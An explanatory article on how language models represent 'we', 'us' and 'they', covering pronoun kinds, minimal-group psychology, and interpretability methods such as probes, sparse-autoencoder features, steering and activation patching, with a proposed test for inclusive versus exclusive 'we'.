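# How language models represent "we", "us" and "they", and what this reveals about group membership and loyalty

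## What collective pronouns mean and how a model's internals are read

The sentence "We should leave before they arrive" contains two collective pronouns, words that stand for a group without naming it. Linguists call the person, thing or group that a word picks out its referent. The referents of "we" and "they" depend on who is speaking and who is listening. If one burglar says the sentence to another, "we" means the two burglars and "they" means the people who live in the house. If a tour guide says it to a full bus, "we" means the guide and all the passengers. If a dinner guest murmurs it to the host, "we" probably means the guest and the guest's husband but not the host, and "they" means people the couple would rather not meet.

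Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write these pronouns all the time. A chatbot's "we" can refer to an unusually wide range of groups, including the chatbot and its user, humanity, a nation, the company that built the chatbot, and other AI systems. Often the word is just a turn of phrase common in human text. But it could also indicate which groups the model treats itself as part of, or even whose interests it would put first, and some of that information may be readable in the numbers the model computes before it produces the word.

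### Kinds of "we" and "they"

The English word "we" can refer to several kinds of group, as can the German "wir". *Who is we?* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer, 2022), a study of speeches in the German parliament, draws on earlier grammars to distinguish them. The table lists these kinds, with most of the examples translated from German.

| Kind of "we" | Who it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
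| Minimal inclusive | Speaker and hearer | "Shall we talk on the phone tomorrow?" |
| Augmented inclusive | Speaker, hearer and others | "Kim arrives at 12. Shall we go to lunch then?" |
| Exclusive | Speaker and others, without the hearer | "We're going to the movies. What are your plans?" |
| Generic | People in general; "one" would do as well | "We will still remember this in 100 years" |
| Collective | A body such as a party or a nation | "We are world champions" |
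| Hearer-oriented | The hearer alone | "How are we feeling today?" |

When a doctor asks a patient "How are we feeling today?", "we" means the patient. People also use the collective "we" for things their group did without them, and most people who say "We are world champions" did not play on the team.

Clusivity is whether "we" includes the person addressed, and many languages mark it with separate words. *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, Cysouw's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, gives the Mandarin pair *zámen* ("I and you", with or without others) and *wǒmen* ("I and some others, but not you"). Of the 200 languages in the chapter's sample, 63 have a special word for each meaning, and 5 more have one only for the inclusive and use the word for "I" to cover the exclusive. Another 120 have a single "we", as English does. In 10, the same word means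 "we" and "I", and 2 have no dedicated form for "we". No European language makes the distinction. A human translator or language model going from English into Tamil or Malay therefore has to decide whether "we" includes the person addressed, which the English sentence leaves open.

Other words in the sentence usually show whether "we" includes the listener. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), which concerns invented languages, lists English sentences labeled for clusivity. "We should all pitch in to clean up" is inclusive, and "We're not happy with your performance" is exclusive, as the word "your" shows. The list also labels as inclusive a sentence that begins "We're going to the movies later, want", the start of an invitation. That label is debatable, because a person being invited is not yet part of the group. Either way, this sentence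 and the exclusive one in the table begin with the same five words, and the words that distinguish them come later.

People do not always agree on who "we" refers to. Rehbein and colleagues had two computational linguists label all 1,163 first-person plural pronouns in 36 speeches, choosing among nine referents such as the country, the government, the parliament and the speaker's party. Overall agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but it varied by referent. On F1, used here to score the match between the two sets of labels out of 100, the annotators reached 92 for the country and 91 for the party, but only 65 for generic "we" and 59 for specific groups of individuals. Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate, since a politician whose "we" could mean several groups can appeal to all of them. The disagreement also limits how well a model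 can be expected to do, since its errors on generic "we" may occur where trained people also disagree.

The same speeches show that speakers who belong to several groups choose which one they mean by "we". Members of the two governing blocs used "we" to mean the government 166 times, out of 167 such uses overall, and to mean their own party only 9 times. Opposition members, who had no government to speak for, used "we" to mean their party far more often.

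"They" normally leaves out both the speaker and the hearer. It also has a singular use, as in "Someone left their umbrella, and they will want it back", and many people use it as their personal pronoun. Only plural "they" is a collective pronoun, so a reader has to work out whether the word refers to one person or several before identifying the group. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022) argues that third-person pronouns, which grammarians have treated as a closed list, now behave more like an open one.

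### In-groups, out-groups and the minimal-group experiments

Social psychologists call the group a person belongs to in a given situation the in-group, and a group the person does not belong to an out-group. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to find how little it takes for people to favour their in-group over an out-group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. English schoolboys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group his answers had put him in, but the assignment was actually random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. Tajfel and Turner (1979) stress in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that nobody could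 award money to themselves, the groups never met, and they had no quarrel.

Participants favoured their own group anyway. Fairness also influenced them, but when they discriminated, they tended to care more about their group's lead than its total. In a made-up example, a participant might choose 9 points for an in-group member and 5 for an out-group member over 12 points each. To test whether people were simply rewarding others with similar tastes, Billig and Tajfel made the assignment openly random in a 1973 experiment. The discrimination persisted, and it was considerably stronger than when participants were told that they had similar tastes but nobody used the word "group". In a later experiment by Turner, people dividing a reward between themselves and a stranger kept relatively less when the stranger was from their in-group.

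Tajfel and Turner's explanation became social identity theory. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others, and in a bare laboratory money is the only thing to compare. The theory applies only if people see the membership as part of who they are; it is not enough for others to define them as a group.

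Other psychologists accept that the behaviour occurs but dispute its cause. Pinter and Greenwald (2011), in *A comparison of minimal group induction procedures*, list social norms and the expectation that in-group members will return the favour as rival explanations. They also cite work in which people discriminated less when a coin toss decided their group than when they chose it themselves. In Pinter and Greenwald's own experiments, students who spent 45 seconds memorising the names of a group's members, without joining it, showed a stronger automatic preference for that group than students assigned to a group showed for theirs. The students who memorised names also identified more with the group on a test comparing how quickly people pair a group's names with words like "I" and "my" and with words like "they" and "them". The first of these experiments had only 42 usable participants. *Manufacturing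 Pessimism* argues more broadly that the design removes merit, need and past dealings, which people normally use to divide things, and that participants may guess what the experimenter wants.

The effect has held up fairly well. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people and found favouritism in every country, though its size varied widely. The odds of a participant giving up some money to benefit a stranger were about 4.6 times higher when the stranger was in the in-group. These groups were not quite minimal, since participants first competed against an out-group member for a bonus, and competition tends to increase bias. According to the entry on social identity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, strong identification does not necessarily lead directly to favouritism, and cooperative settings can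 reduce it. Researchers have since run versions of these experiments on language models.

### Language models and the assistant persona

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token given the ones before it:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a huge collection of mostly human writing well. Nearly every "we" in that collection comes from a human. The resulting model can continue a trade union leaflet, a papal letter or a football chant, using the sort of "we" that suits each. In post-training, the developers train it further on example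 conversations and on ratings or automatic scores of its replies, so that it answers as one helpful, fairly even-tempered character, called the assistant persona. On one account, the persona selection model, post-training mostly picks this character out of the many that pre-training taught the network to write. When a chatbot uses "we", the speaker is therefore primarily the persona, and the same network will use "we" as a Roman senator if a user asks it to play one.

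The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes new numbers from the list and adds them to it, partly using information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, unlike its weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

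Information in these models flows only forwards along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences because the words that show which kind of bar it is come later. Similarly, the activations at "We" in "We're going to the movies" are identical whether a question or an invitation follows, as long as the preceding text is the same. A researcher looking for clusivity at "We" would find only a guess based on earlier context, and would need to look at activations after the clue instead.

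### Probes, features, steering and swaps

The simplest way to read activations is a linear probe, a small classifier separate from the model. Suppose a researcher has a thousand sentences with "we", each labelled inclusive or exclusive. The researcher runs them through the model, records the activations x at a chosen layer and token, and fits a vector of weights w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

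comes out near 1 for the inclusive sentences and near 0 for the exclusive ones. Here w · x is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it has not seen. If it does well, the activations contain clusivity, or something that goes along with it, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

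A probe can score well without detecting the property it was trained to find, for example by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's score is little evidence that the model represents the property. A probe for clusivity could also fail in a subtler way. Work on conversational English that Rehbein and colleagues cite suggests that different uses of "we" tend to come with different tenses and modal verbs, so the probe could end up detecting a word such as "should" instead of clusivity.

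A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels. It is a second, small network that converts the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the number of nonzero entries. Each entry of z corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call that direction a feature if it tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content, such as baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. People or another model label the features afterwards, and the list of features is not guaranteed to be complete. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that these features do not consistently beat plain linear baselines on probing tasks.

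Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher takes a direction d, from a probe or an autoencoder, and adds some amount of it while the model is running. Jørgensen and Hansen hold a feature at a chosen level α and put back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If a is the level the feature had on its own, their procedure reduces to

x′ = x + (α − a)d

so every other part of the activations stays as it was. If d is a feature for baseball and the model starts to bring baseball into a recipe, the feature influences the output. This is a causal test, an experiment that changes an internal representation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A hard enough push will damage almost any text, which is why the benchmark Jørgensen and Hansen use also grades fluency and whether the model still follows its instructions. On that benchmark, simply asking for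 baseball in the prompt still works better than steering.

Researchers can also copy activations from one input into another, which they call activation patching. For example, the opening sentence could be spoken by the burglar to a partner or by the guest to the host. If the model is asked whether the listener is leaving, the right answer is yes in the first case and no in the second. Researchers then copy the activations at one layer and one token from the burglar run into the guest run. If the answer changes to yes, something in the copied activations was enough to change it. The copy includes all the information at that layer and token, including any about the burglary, so the two inputs should differ as little as possible apart from the referent.

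### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can detect information that a model does not use. Suppose a tiny model only chooses between "am" and "are" after a pronoun, and its activations are two numbers, x = (n, c). n is 1 for "we" and 0 for "I", while c is +1 for an inclusive "we", −1 for an exclusive "we" and 0 for "I". The model writes "are" if n is above 0.5 and "am" otherwise. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 distinguishes inclusive from exclusive "we" perfectly. If a researcher sets c to zero everywhere, the probe drops to chance, but the model's output stays the same. Steering along c would not change the output either, because the output depends only on n.

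Probes can also recover information that a trained network may not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as tense, with networks whose tasks did not, and probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a measure of distance, and which open bracket was due to be closed next. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while cutting the attention link to the bracket due for closing severely reduced it. These are different kinds of intervention, so the comparison is a little uneven, but the near-zero effect of the deletions still suggests that the models relied little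 on those directions.

A failed probe also doesn't show that a model lacks a representation. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in the middle layers that affected the count even though probes could barely read it from them. It also found activations in the last layer that probes could read easily but that no longer affected the count. Even when a probe succeeds, the direction it finds may differ slightly from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took apart a probe that separates true from false statements and showed that the features closest to its direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour, which could only be found by intervening.

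Researchers also need to specify what a model uses a representation for. A model might rely on clusivity when it translates into Tamil and ignore it when it divides money between two people. A causal test shows only that a representation matters for the behaviour the researchers measured.

### Five things that are easy to run together

Suppose a model reads and writes documents for a bakers' union. At least five different things could be true of it.

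1. It resolves the pronoun: asked who "we" are in the union's leaflet, it answers that they are the bakers.
2. It speaks as a member, writing "We bakers deserve better hours" in a press release because someone asked for one.
3. It identifies with the group. The bakers are part of its self-conception, meaning what it takes its "I" to refer to, and it places itself among them when no one has given it that role.
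4. It favours the group: given two equally good applications, it ranks the baker's higher because the applicant is a baker.
5. It is loyal to the union, with a stable disposition to advance the union's interests even at a cost to its task or to other parties.

None of these guarantees the next. Translators resolve pronouns for groups they do not belong to, and ghostwriters write as members of such groups. A referee can feel Welsh and still award a penalty to England. Tajfel's participants favoured groups that had existed for only a few minutes, which is hardly loyalty in the sense of a stable disposition. Loyalty does not need membership either, since a bodyguard may take great risks for a family without being part of it. The bodyguard's case may be the most relevant to language models. A model's principals, the people or organisations whose interests or instructions it is supposed to serve,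 are usually not groups it could plausibly belong to, so it could be loyal to a company without ever calling it "we".

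## How models work out whom a pronoun refers to

Resolving a pronoun is the easiest of these five things to test because there is usually a right answer. Most of what researchers know about how models do it comes from studies of singular pronouns such as "he" and "she". No published study appears to have decoded from a model's activations whether "we" includes the listener (inclusive) or leaves them out (exclusive), so any account of how models handle this distinction internally is inferred from related work.

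Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) made an early attempt to look inside models in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*. The researchers probed an LSTM, which is an older kind of network, and a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer did better throughout. Both networks had learned grammatical constraints better than they had learned which person or thing a pronoun refers to, though there were traces of that too. Grammar gives very little help with "we", because it shows only that the word is first person and plural. The reader has to use other information to work out who is included.

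### Choosing between "he", "she" and "they"

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, examined a task called pronoun fidelity: once a text has used a pronoun for someone, the model should use the same one again. Here is an invented example in the same form as theirs:

"The technician thought they had fixed the boiler. The customer was glad; she had been cold. The technician said that ___ would send a bill."

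The right answer is "they", which here refers to one technician. People almost never get such items wrong, but models often do. Trinley and colleagues tested three mechanisms that could produce a model's answer:

- **Binding:** the model links "technician" to "they" when it reads the opening sentence, and retrieves the pair later. It answers "they".
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun. It answers "she".
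- **Stereotype:** the model uses the pronoun it associates with the job. Without other information, eight of the ten models in the study preferred "he" for a technician.

The paper calls the first mechanism "group binding", but "group" here means an occupation and its pronoun, such as "technician" and "they", not a social group. The study covers only "he", "she" and singular "they", so it includes no collective pronouns.

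The ten models come from four families and date from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives their accuracy with and without the sentence about the customer, and two scores for how well a combination of the mechanisms predicts their answers.

| Model | Correct, no customer | Correct, with customer | Fit of all three mechanisms | Fit without binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 51% | 0.970 | 0.974 |
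| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 49% | 0.943 | 0.934 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 80% | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94% | 74% | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 43% | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93% | 82% | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 55% | 43% | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70% | 46% | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71% | 64% | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 85% | 52% | 0.991 | 0.987 |

Guessing at random among the three pronouns would give 33% accuracy. Including the customer's sentence lowers every model's accuracy, and accuracy also differs widely between pronouns, which the averages don't show. With that sentence included, Qwen2.5 7B was right 90% of the time when the answer was "he" and 4% of the time when it was "they". Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time for "they" and 24% for "she".

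To find the mechanisms inside the models, Trinley and colleagues used a refined version of activation patching called distributed alignment search. It copies only part of the activations from a donor text into a recipient text. To do so, it learns a new set of axes for the space of activations, given by a rotation R, and a mask m of ones and zeros that marks which axes to copy:

x′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ R x_recipient + m ⊙ R x_donor]

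where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose a model has just two activations, with values (3, 1) in the recipient and (2, 4) in the donor, and what matters for the output is the difference between them. Copying only the difference keeps the recipient's sum of 4 and takes the donor's difference of −2, which gives (1, 3). No copying of individual activations could have done that.

In a version of the boiler example, the recipient text might refer to a technician as "they" and a customer as "he". The donor text refers to a technician as "she" and has no customer. If the copied axes carry binding, the model's answer should change from "they" to "she", a word that doesn't appear in the recipient text. The researchers train the axes to produce the change that a given mechanism predicts, then count how often the prediction holds on new examples.

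This swap does not rule out recency, since "she" is also the latest pronoun in the donor. The team therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each designed to separate one mechanism from the other two, and tested the axes learned for each mechanism on all three. In the six smaller models where they trained axes, they could recover every mechanism at some layer, with success rates between 60% and 100%. The recency axes were clearly distinct. In Gemma 2 9B, they worked 99% of the time on the dataset that isolates recency and at most 12% of the time on the others. The axes for binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same data, perhaps because both mechanisms link a pronoun to the word "technician". The paper's text and tables give different layers for OLMo 2 7B, so the location of each mechanism in the network is less certain.

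### What "91 to 99.5% of behaviour" means

The study's headline result is that a mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour. The mixture gives each pronoun a score:

score(a) = w_B · [a = b] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

Here b, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In the boiler example, with made-up weights of 0.4 for binding, 1.6 for recency and 1.0 for stereotype, "she" gets 54%, "he" 30% and "they" 16%. This model would use the customer's pronoun for the technician more often than not.

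The 91 to 99.5% is a score for how similar the mixture's probabilities are to the model's, where 1 means identical. It is not the share of answers that were correct or correctly predicted. A poor prediction can still score high. If the model's probabilities were 54%, 30% and 16%, a prediction of one third each would score about 0.96, though it would score only 0.54 if the model were certain of its answer. Mixtures with just one mechanism already score between 0.70 and 0.99, so combining all three often improves the score only modestly.

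Removing binding from the mixture barely changes the fit for most models and improves it for OLMo 2 13B. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, but this is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the better models. Qwen2.5 72B still gets 82% of items right with the customer present, and a model that always repeated the latest pronoun would get them all wrong. One possible explanation is that the formula gives recency and stereotype a separate weight for each pronoun but gives binding only one weight, so recency and stereotype can fit the data more flexibly. The probabilities also come from runs in which the team had overwritten some activations, and may differ in ordinary runs.

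In a separate experiment on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, binding played a larger role. In OLMo 2 1B, switching off 11 heads that copy the technician's own pronoun reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads barely changed it. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off a single head that copies the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. These figures come from only 50 examples each, but they suggest that the routes compete and that a model may give the wrong answer even when it has the right one available. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such reliance on a few heads for the technician's pronoun.

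These findings come from English sentences built from templates, with at most one extra person, and the ten models answer without writing out any reasoning first. Trinley and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models make different errors, so today's leading systems may work differently. They also summarise work on entity binding, the more general problem of tracking which attributes belong to which thing. Prakash and colleagues traced binding to attention heads that follow entities by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position alone works poorly when a text has many entities, so models combine it with other mechanisms.

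Plural pronouns make the problem harder. In "The technician phoned the customer, and they agreed on a price", the model has to combine two people into a group that the text never names. "We" includes the speaker, whom the text may not mention. Models probably take similar shortcuts with these pronouns. A model could take "we" to mean the group that the text mentioned last, or the group that such speakers usually mean, such as the country when the speaker is a politician. This is a conjecture, but results from the German parliament are consistent with part of it.

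### Resolving "we" in parliament and in invented languages

Rehbein and colleagues labelled uses of "we" by hand and also tried to predict the labels automatically. Always choosing the most common referent for each form of the word was right 36.6% of the time. A simple classifier that used the 20 words on either side reached 49.3%. A German version of BERT, an early transformer that is not a chatbot, reached 50.2% after training on the hand-labelled speeches.

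The team also wrote 40 patterns to label more pronouns automatically. For example, a "we" followed directly by a party's name means the party. The patterns labelled over 36,000 pronouns from other debates. A model trained on these was 97.6% accurate on new pronouns labelled by the same patterns, but using them as extra training data raised accuracy on the human labels only to 51.8%. The model had learned to recognise the patterns, which is much easier than working out whom a politician means. A probe trained on sentences that share a few templates could fail in the same way, by learning to recognise the templates.

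BERT probably scored low partly because its input included the paragraph containing the pronoun but not the speaker's name or party. "We have fought unemployment" probably refers to the government if a minister says it, but probably not if an opposition member does. Governing-bloc members produced all but one of the uses that meant the government, so knowing the speaker's party would alone have prevented many mistakes, and Rehbein and colleagues suggest adding it to the input. Larger models that read the whole speech and recognise the speaker would very likely do better, though we can't tell from BERT's results by how much.

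*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* deals more directly with clusivity, which is whether a language has separate inclusive and exclusive forms of "we". Clusivity is one of several dozen settings in the paper's invented grammars. The researchers gave six models English sentences and the rules of an invented grammar, and asked them to convert the sentences one rule at a time. The models had to produce English words in the new order, with tags for features such as case and tense. The test set has 45 sentences in nine grammars, loosely based on languages such as Fijian, Turkish and Welsh, plus a deliberately strange one. The error score averages mistakes in word order and in tags, so lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 14.7 after seeing four worked examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.1.

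These averages combine clusivity with everything else, and "we" makes up only a small part of the material, so a model could score well and still choose the wrong "we" every time. The same work includes English sentences that a language model wrote and labelled. Most of the labels are sensible, but they are weak evidence that models know the difference between inclusive and exclusive "we". A model writing its own examples can choose the label "exclusive" first and then write a sentence to fit, which is different from working out what "we" means in someone else's sentence.

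### Features labelled "we" and "us"

Sparse autoencoders can also be used, and they may find features for "we" that nobody was looking for. Neuronpedia, a public website, catalogues sparse autoencoder features for many models. It gives each feature a label, usually written by another language model that has seen texts in which the feature is active, and lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. These lists typically come from comparing the feature's direction with each token's direction in the model's output, which ignores the effects of later layers.

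GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, has a feature labelled "instances of the word 'we'", which promotes "we", "our", "ourselves" and "us". The feature comes from the activations just before the first layer, when the model has only looked up the token and its position. Attention has not yet brought in anything from the preceding words, so the feature cannot depend on whom "we" refers to.

Features in later layers could in principle track the referent, because by then the pronoun's representation includes information from the context. Neuronpedia lists a layer 8 feature, labelled as the pronoun "we", that promotes "'re", "succeed", "fail" and "wanna". These are mostly words that often follow "we", whoever it refers to. A layer 7 feature, labelled "us" and "inclusive language", promotes "gaze", "imagination", "democracies" and "ankind", presumably the end of "mankind" or "humankind".

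The most suggestive case is a feature in layer 9, which Neuronpedia labels both as pronouns with verbs of self-reflection and as collective human experiences. It promotes "ourselves", "unconsciously", "instinctively", "mortals" and "humans". These seem to fit the "we" of an essay on human nature, as in "we instinctively trust a familiar face", so the feature may represent "we" when it means humanity.

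The feature could equally track the topic, since essays about the mind often use "we" along with "perceive" and "subconscious". If it tracks the referent, it should be active in "We humans have paid our taxes for centuries" and much less active in "We at the clinic study the subconscious". If it tracks the topic, the reverse should hold, and it should also be active in "People perceive faces instinctively", which has no "we". The public label and word list are not enough to tell which it tracks.

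Features in newer models look more general, but the generality is grammatical. A feature of Gemma 2 9B on Neuronpedia promotes "we" in English, Thai and Russian, as well as the Czech for "we are" and the Finnish for "to us". The larger Gemma 3 12B has a similar feature, found with the autoencoders from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "we" forms of verbs in Russian, Persian, Spanish and Turkish. These models seem to have something like a direction for the first person plural that is not tied to one English word. Such a direction is useful for translation, but it doesn't distinguish one group from another.

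Another feature of Gemma 3 12B on Neuronpedia has a label that mentions "inclusive first-person plural references", but its word list suggests that it doesn't distinguish inclusive from exclusive "we". The list includes the Gujarati and Marathi verb forms for "we are". Both languages have separate pronouns for inclusive and exclusive "we", but these verb forms go with either. Nothing on the list is specific to the inclusive. The model that wrote the label may have used "inclusive" loosely, in the sense that any "we" sounds inclusive.

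### When a label does not match the effect

Some labels fit even less well. Neuronpedia has a GPT-2 Small feature labelled "references to 'us' and 'them' dynamics", but it promotes "nor", "whatsoever" and "anymore", so its effect on the next word seems to have more to do with negation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature that Neuronpedia labels "inclusivity or group identity" promotes unrelated words, and only weakly. A feature in that model's chat version has two conflicting automatic labels on Neuronpedia, "ade" and first-person plural pronouns.

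A label can also describe a feature's input correctly but mislead readers about its output. Neuronpedia labels a second Gemma 2 9B feature as first-person plural pronouns, yet the feature suppresses "we" and "our" along with their Chinese and Japanese equivalents, plausibly because it is active just after "we", where the next word is almost never another "we". Despite its label, amplifying the feature would probably make the model use less collective language.

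Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran the clearest experiment on this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied a feature of the small chat model Gemma 2 2B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer plus comparison with humans" because it was most active in replies such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". They added c times the feature's direction to the model's activations and asked the model three open questions, such as what fascinates it. Without steering, 97% of replies contained a disclaimer and 6% used a collective voice, defined as at least two plural first-person pronouns near the start and more plural ones than singular. At c = −200, disclaimers fell to 61% and the collective voice rose to 100%. One reply began "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'".

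The text stayed fluent at that setting, with about as varied a vocabulary as before, so the change was not caused by damage to the model's output. Nobody would have predicted it from the label. But there were only 36 replies per setting, and a screen of 50 features in another model, Qwen3 1.7B, found no similar switch that left the text coherent, so such cases may be uncommon. The broader mismatch between labels and effects has more support. Arad and colleagues, cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, found that features whose labels match their inputs well rarely have a clear effect on outputs.

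A good automatic score shows that a label helps to predict where a feature is active, but not that every detail in the label is right, and for "we" those details are what matter. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate a trained network from one with random weights. It includes a feature for the word "you" whose label describes a second-person singular pronoun in direct address, often to a reader receiving advice. The label scores 0.96 on one automatic test. Yet English "you" can be singular or plural, and a label that just said "the word 'you'" might have scored as well.

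### Designing a probe for clusivity

A direct test would use sentences that keep the wording around "we" the same and change only the people. The clues have to come before the pronoun, because activations at "we" cannot reflect later words. One possible template is "Tom is going to the match with Maya, and Priya is staying at home. Maya tells Tom, 'We leave at six.'" Varying whether Tom or Priya goes, and which of them Maya tells, gives four versions.

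| Going with Maya | Maya tells | "We" in "We leave at six" |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Tom | Inclusive |
| Tom | Priya | Exclusive |
| Priya | Priya | Inclusive |
| Priya | Tom | Exclusive |

Each name appears equally often in the inclusive and exclusive versions, so no single name gives the answer away. A linear probe also cannot get all four right by adding up separate clues about who is going and whom Maya tells. Let t be 1 if Tom is going and 0 if Priya is, and let a be 1 if Maya tells Tom and 0 if she tells Priya. A probe that used only these facts would compute

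s(t, a) = αt + βa + γ

and call the sentence inclusive if s is positive. The two inclusive versions have scores that add up to s(1, 1) + s(0, 0) = α + β + 2γ. The two exclusive versions add up to s(1, 0) + s(0, 1), which is also α + β + 2γ. The inclusive total would have to be positive and the exclusive total negative, which is impossible if they are equal. Such a probe can classify at most three of the four versions correctly. Accuracy well above 75% would therefore mean that the model's activations already combine the two facts.

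Even that would need a check, because networks with random weights also mix their inputs in complicated ways, and a probe may be able to exploit this. The researchers should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. They should also run it on the activations before the first layer, where "We" is identical in every version and the probe should do no better than chance.

The parliamentary patterns show why the test should hold out whole wordings, not just individual sentences. Fifty wordings, 40 sets of names and four versions of each would give 8,000 items. The probe could train on 40 wordings and be tested on the other 10, with new names as well. The wordings should vary in verb and tense, use "us" and "our" as well as "we", and mention who goes and who stays in both orders. Otherwise the probe might learn, for instance, that the person mentioned last is usually left out.

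A language that distinguishes "we" including the listener (inclusive) from "we" excluding the listener (exclusive) provides an independent check. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025) gives the example of Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea. Indonesian, which has "kita" for inclusive "we" and "kami" for exclusive "we", may be a better choice for most models because their training data contains far more of it than of Tok Pisin. Casual speakers sometimes use "kita" for both, so the test should use standard written Indonesian.

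The researchers should first check that the model knows the language well enough. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages and found that models which translate competently are often poor at spotting grammatical errors. The best model scored only 0.36 at this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although linguists had picked the hardest items. Translation quality also closely followed a language's share of web text. Indonesian makes up about 1.1% of the paper's web sample and Fijian, which also marks clusivity, about 0.0001%. A model could therefore easily fail a pronoun test in Fijian because it doesn't know the language well enough.

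The probe should be trained on English and tested on Indonesian. Indonesian has separate words for a "we" that includes the listener ("kita") and one that doesn't ("kami"), so a probe trained on Indonesian could just learn to tell the two words apart. English uses "we" for both, so a probe trained on English can't rely on the word alone. If it then separates the Indonesian pronouns correctly, the model probably represents this distinction, called clusivity, in a form that the two languages share.

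The causal test could use translation too. The researchers ask the model to put Maya's words into Indonesian, where the sentence starts with the pronoun, and measure

L = log P(kita) − log P(kami)

which is positive when the model prefers the inclusive word. They could then copy part of the activations between versions, with axes learned by distributed alignment search. In the linguistic tasks in *CausalGym* (2024), directions learned in this way changed outputs more than probe directions did, by anything from a hair to about nine times. Since these axes are trained to change the output, the test has to use new sentences, and random axes should serve as a comparison.

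Suppose that in the recipient, Tom is going and Maya tells Tom, and that L is +3, so "kita" is about 20 times as likely as "kami". Two donors have an exclusive "we". In one, Tom is going and Maya tells Priya, and in the other, Priya is going and Maya tells Tom. If the copied axes carry clusivity, both donors should lower L, perhaps to −2. If the axes carry only the listener's identity, the donor in which Maya tells Tom should leave L unchanged. If they carry only who is going, the donor in which Tom is going should leave it unchanged. A donor in which Priya is going and Maya tells Priya is inclusive, so "kita" should remain more likely.

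The model might work out clusivity only when it has to choose the Indonesian word, rather than when it reads "We", so swaps at both points are worth trying. A swap just before the Indonesian word may simply copy an instruction to write "kami". To rule that out, the researchers can make the same swap and ask in English whether the person Maya is talking to will be at the match. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model uses the copied axes to work out whether "we" includes the listener, and not only to select an Indonesian word.

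## How models represent speakers, listeners and the groups they belong to

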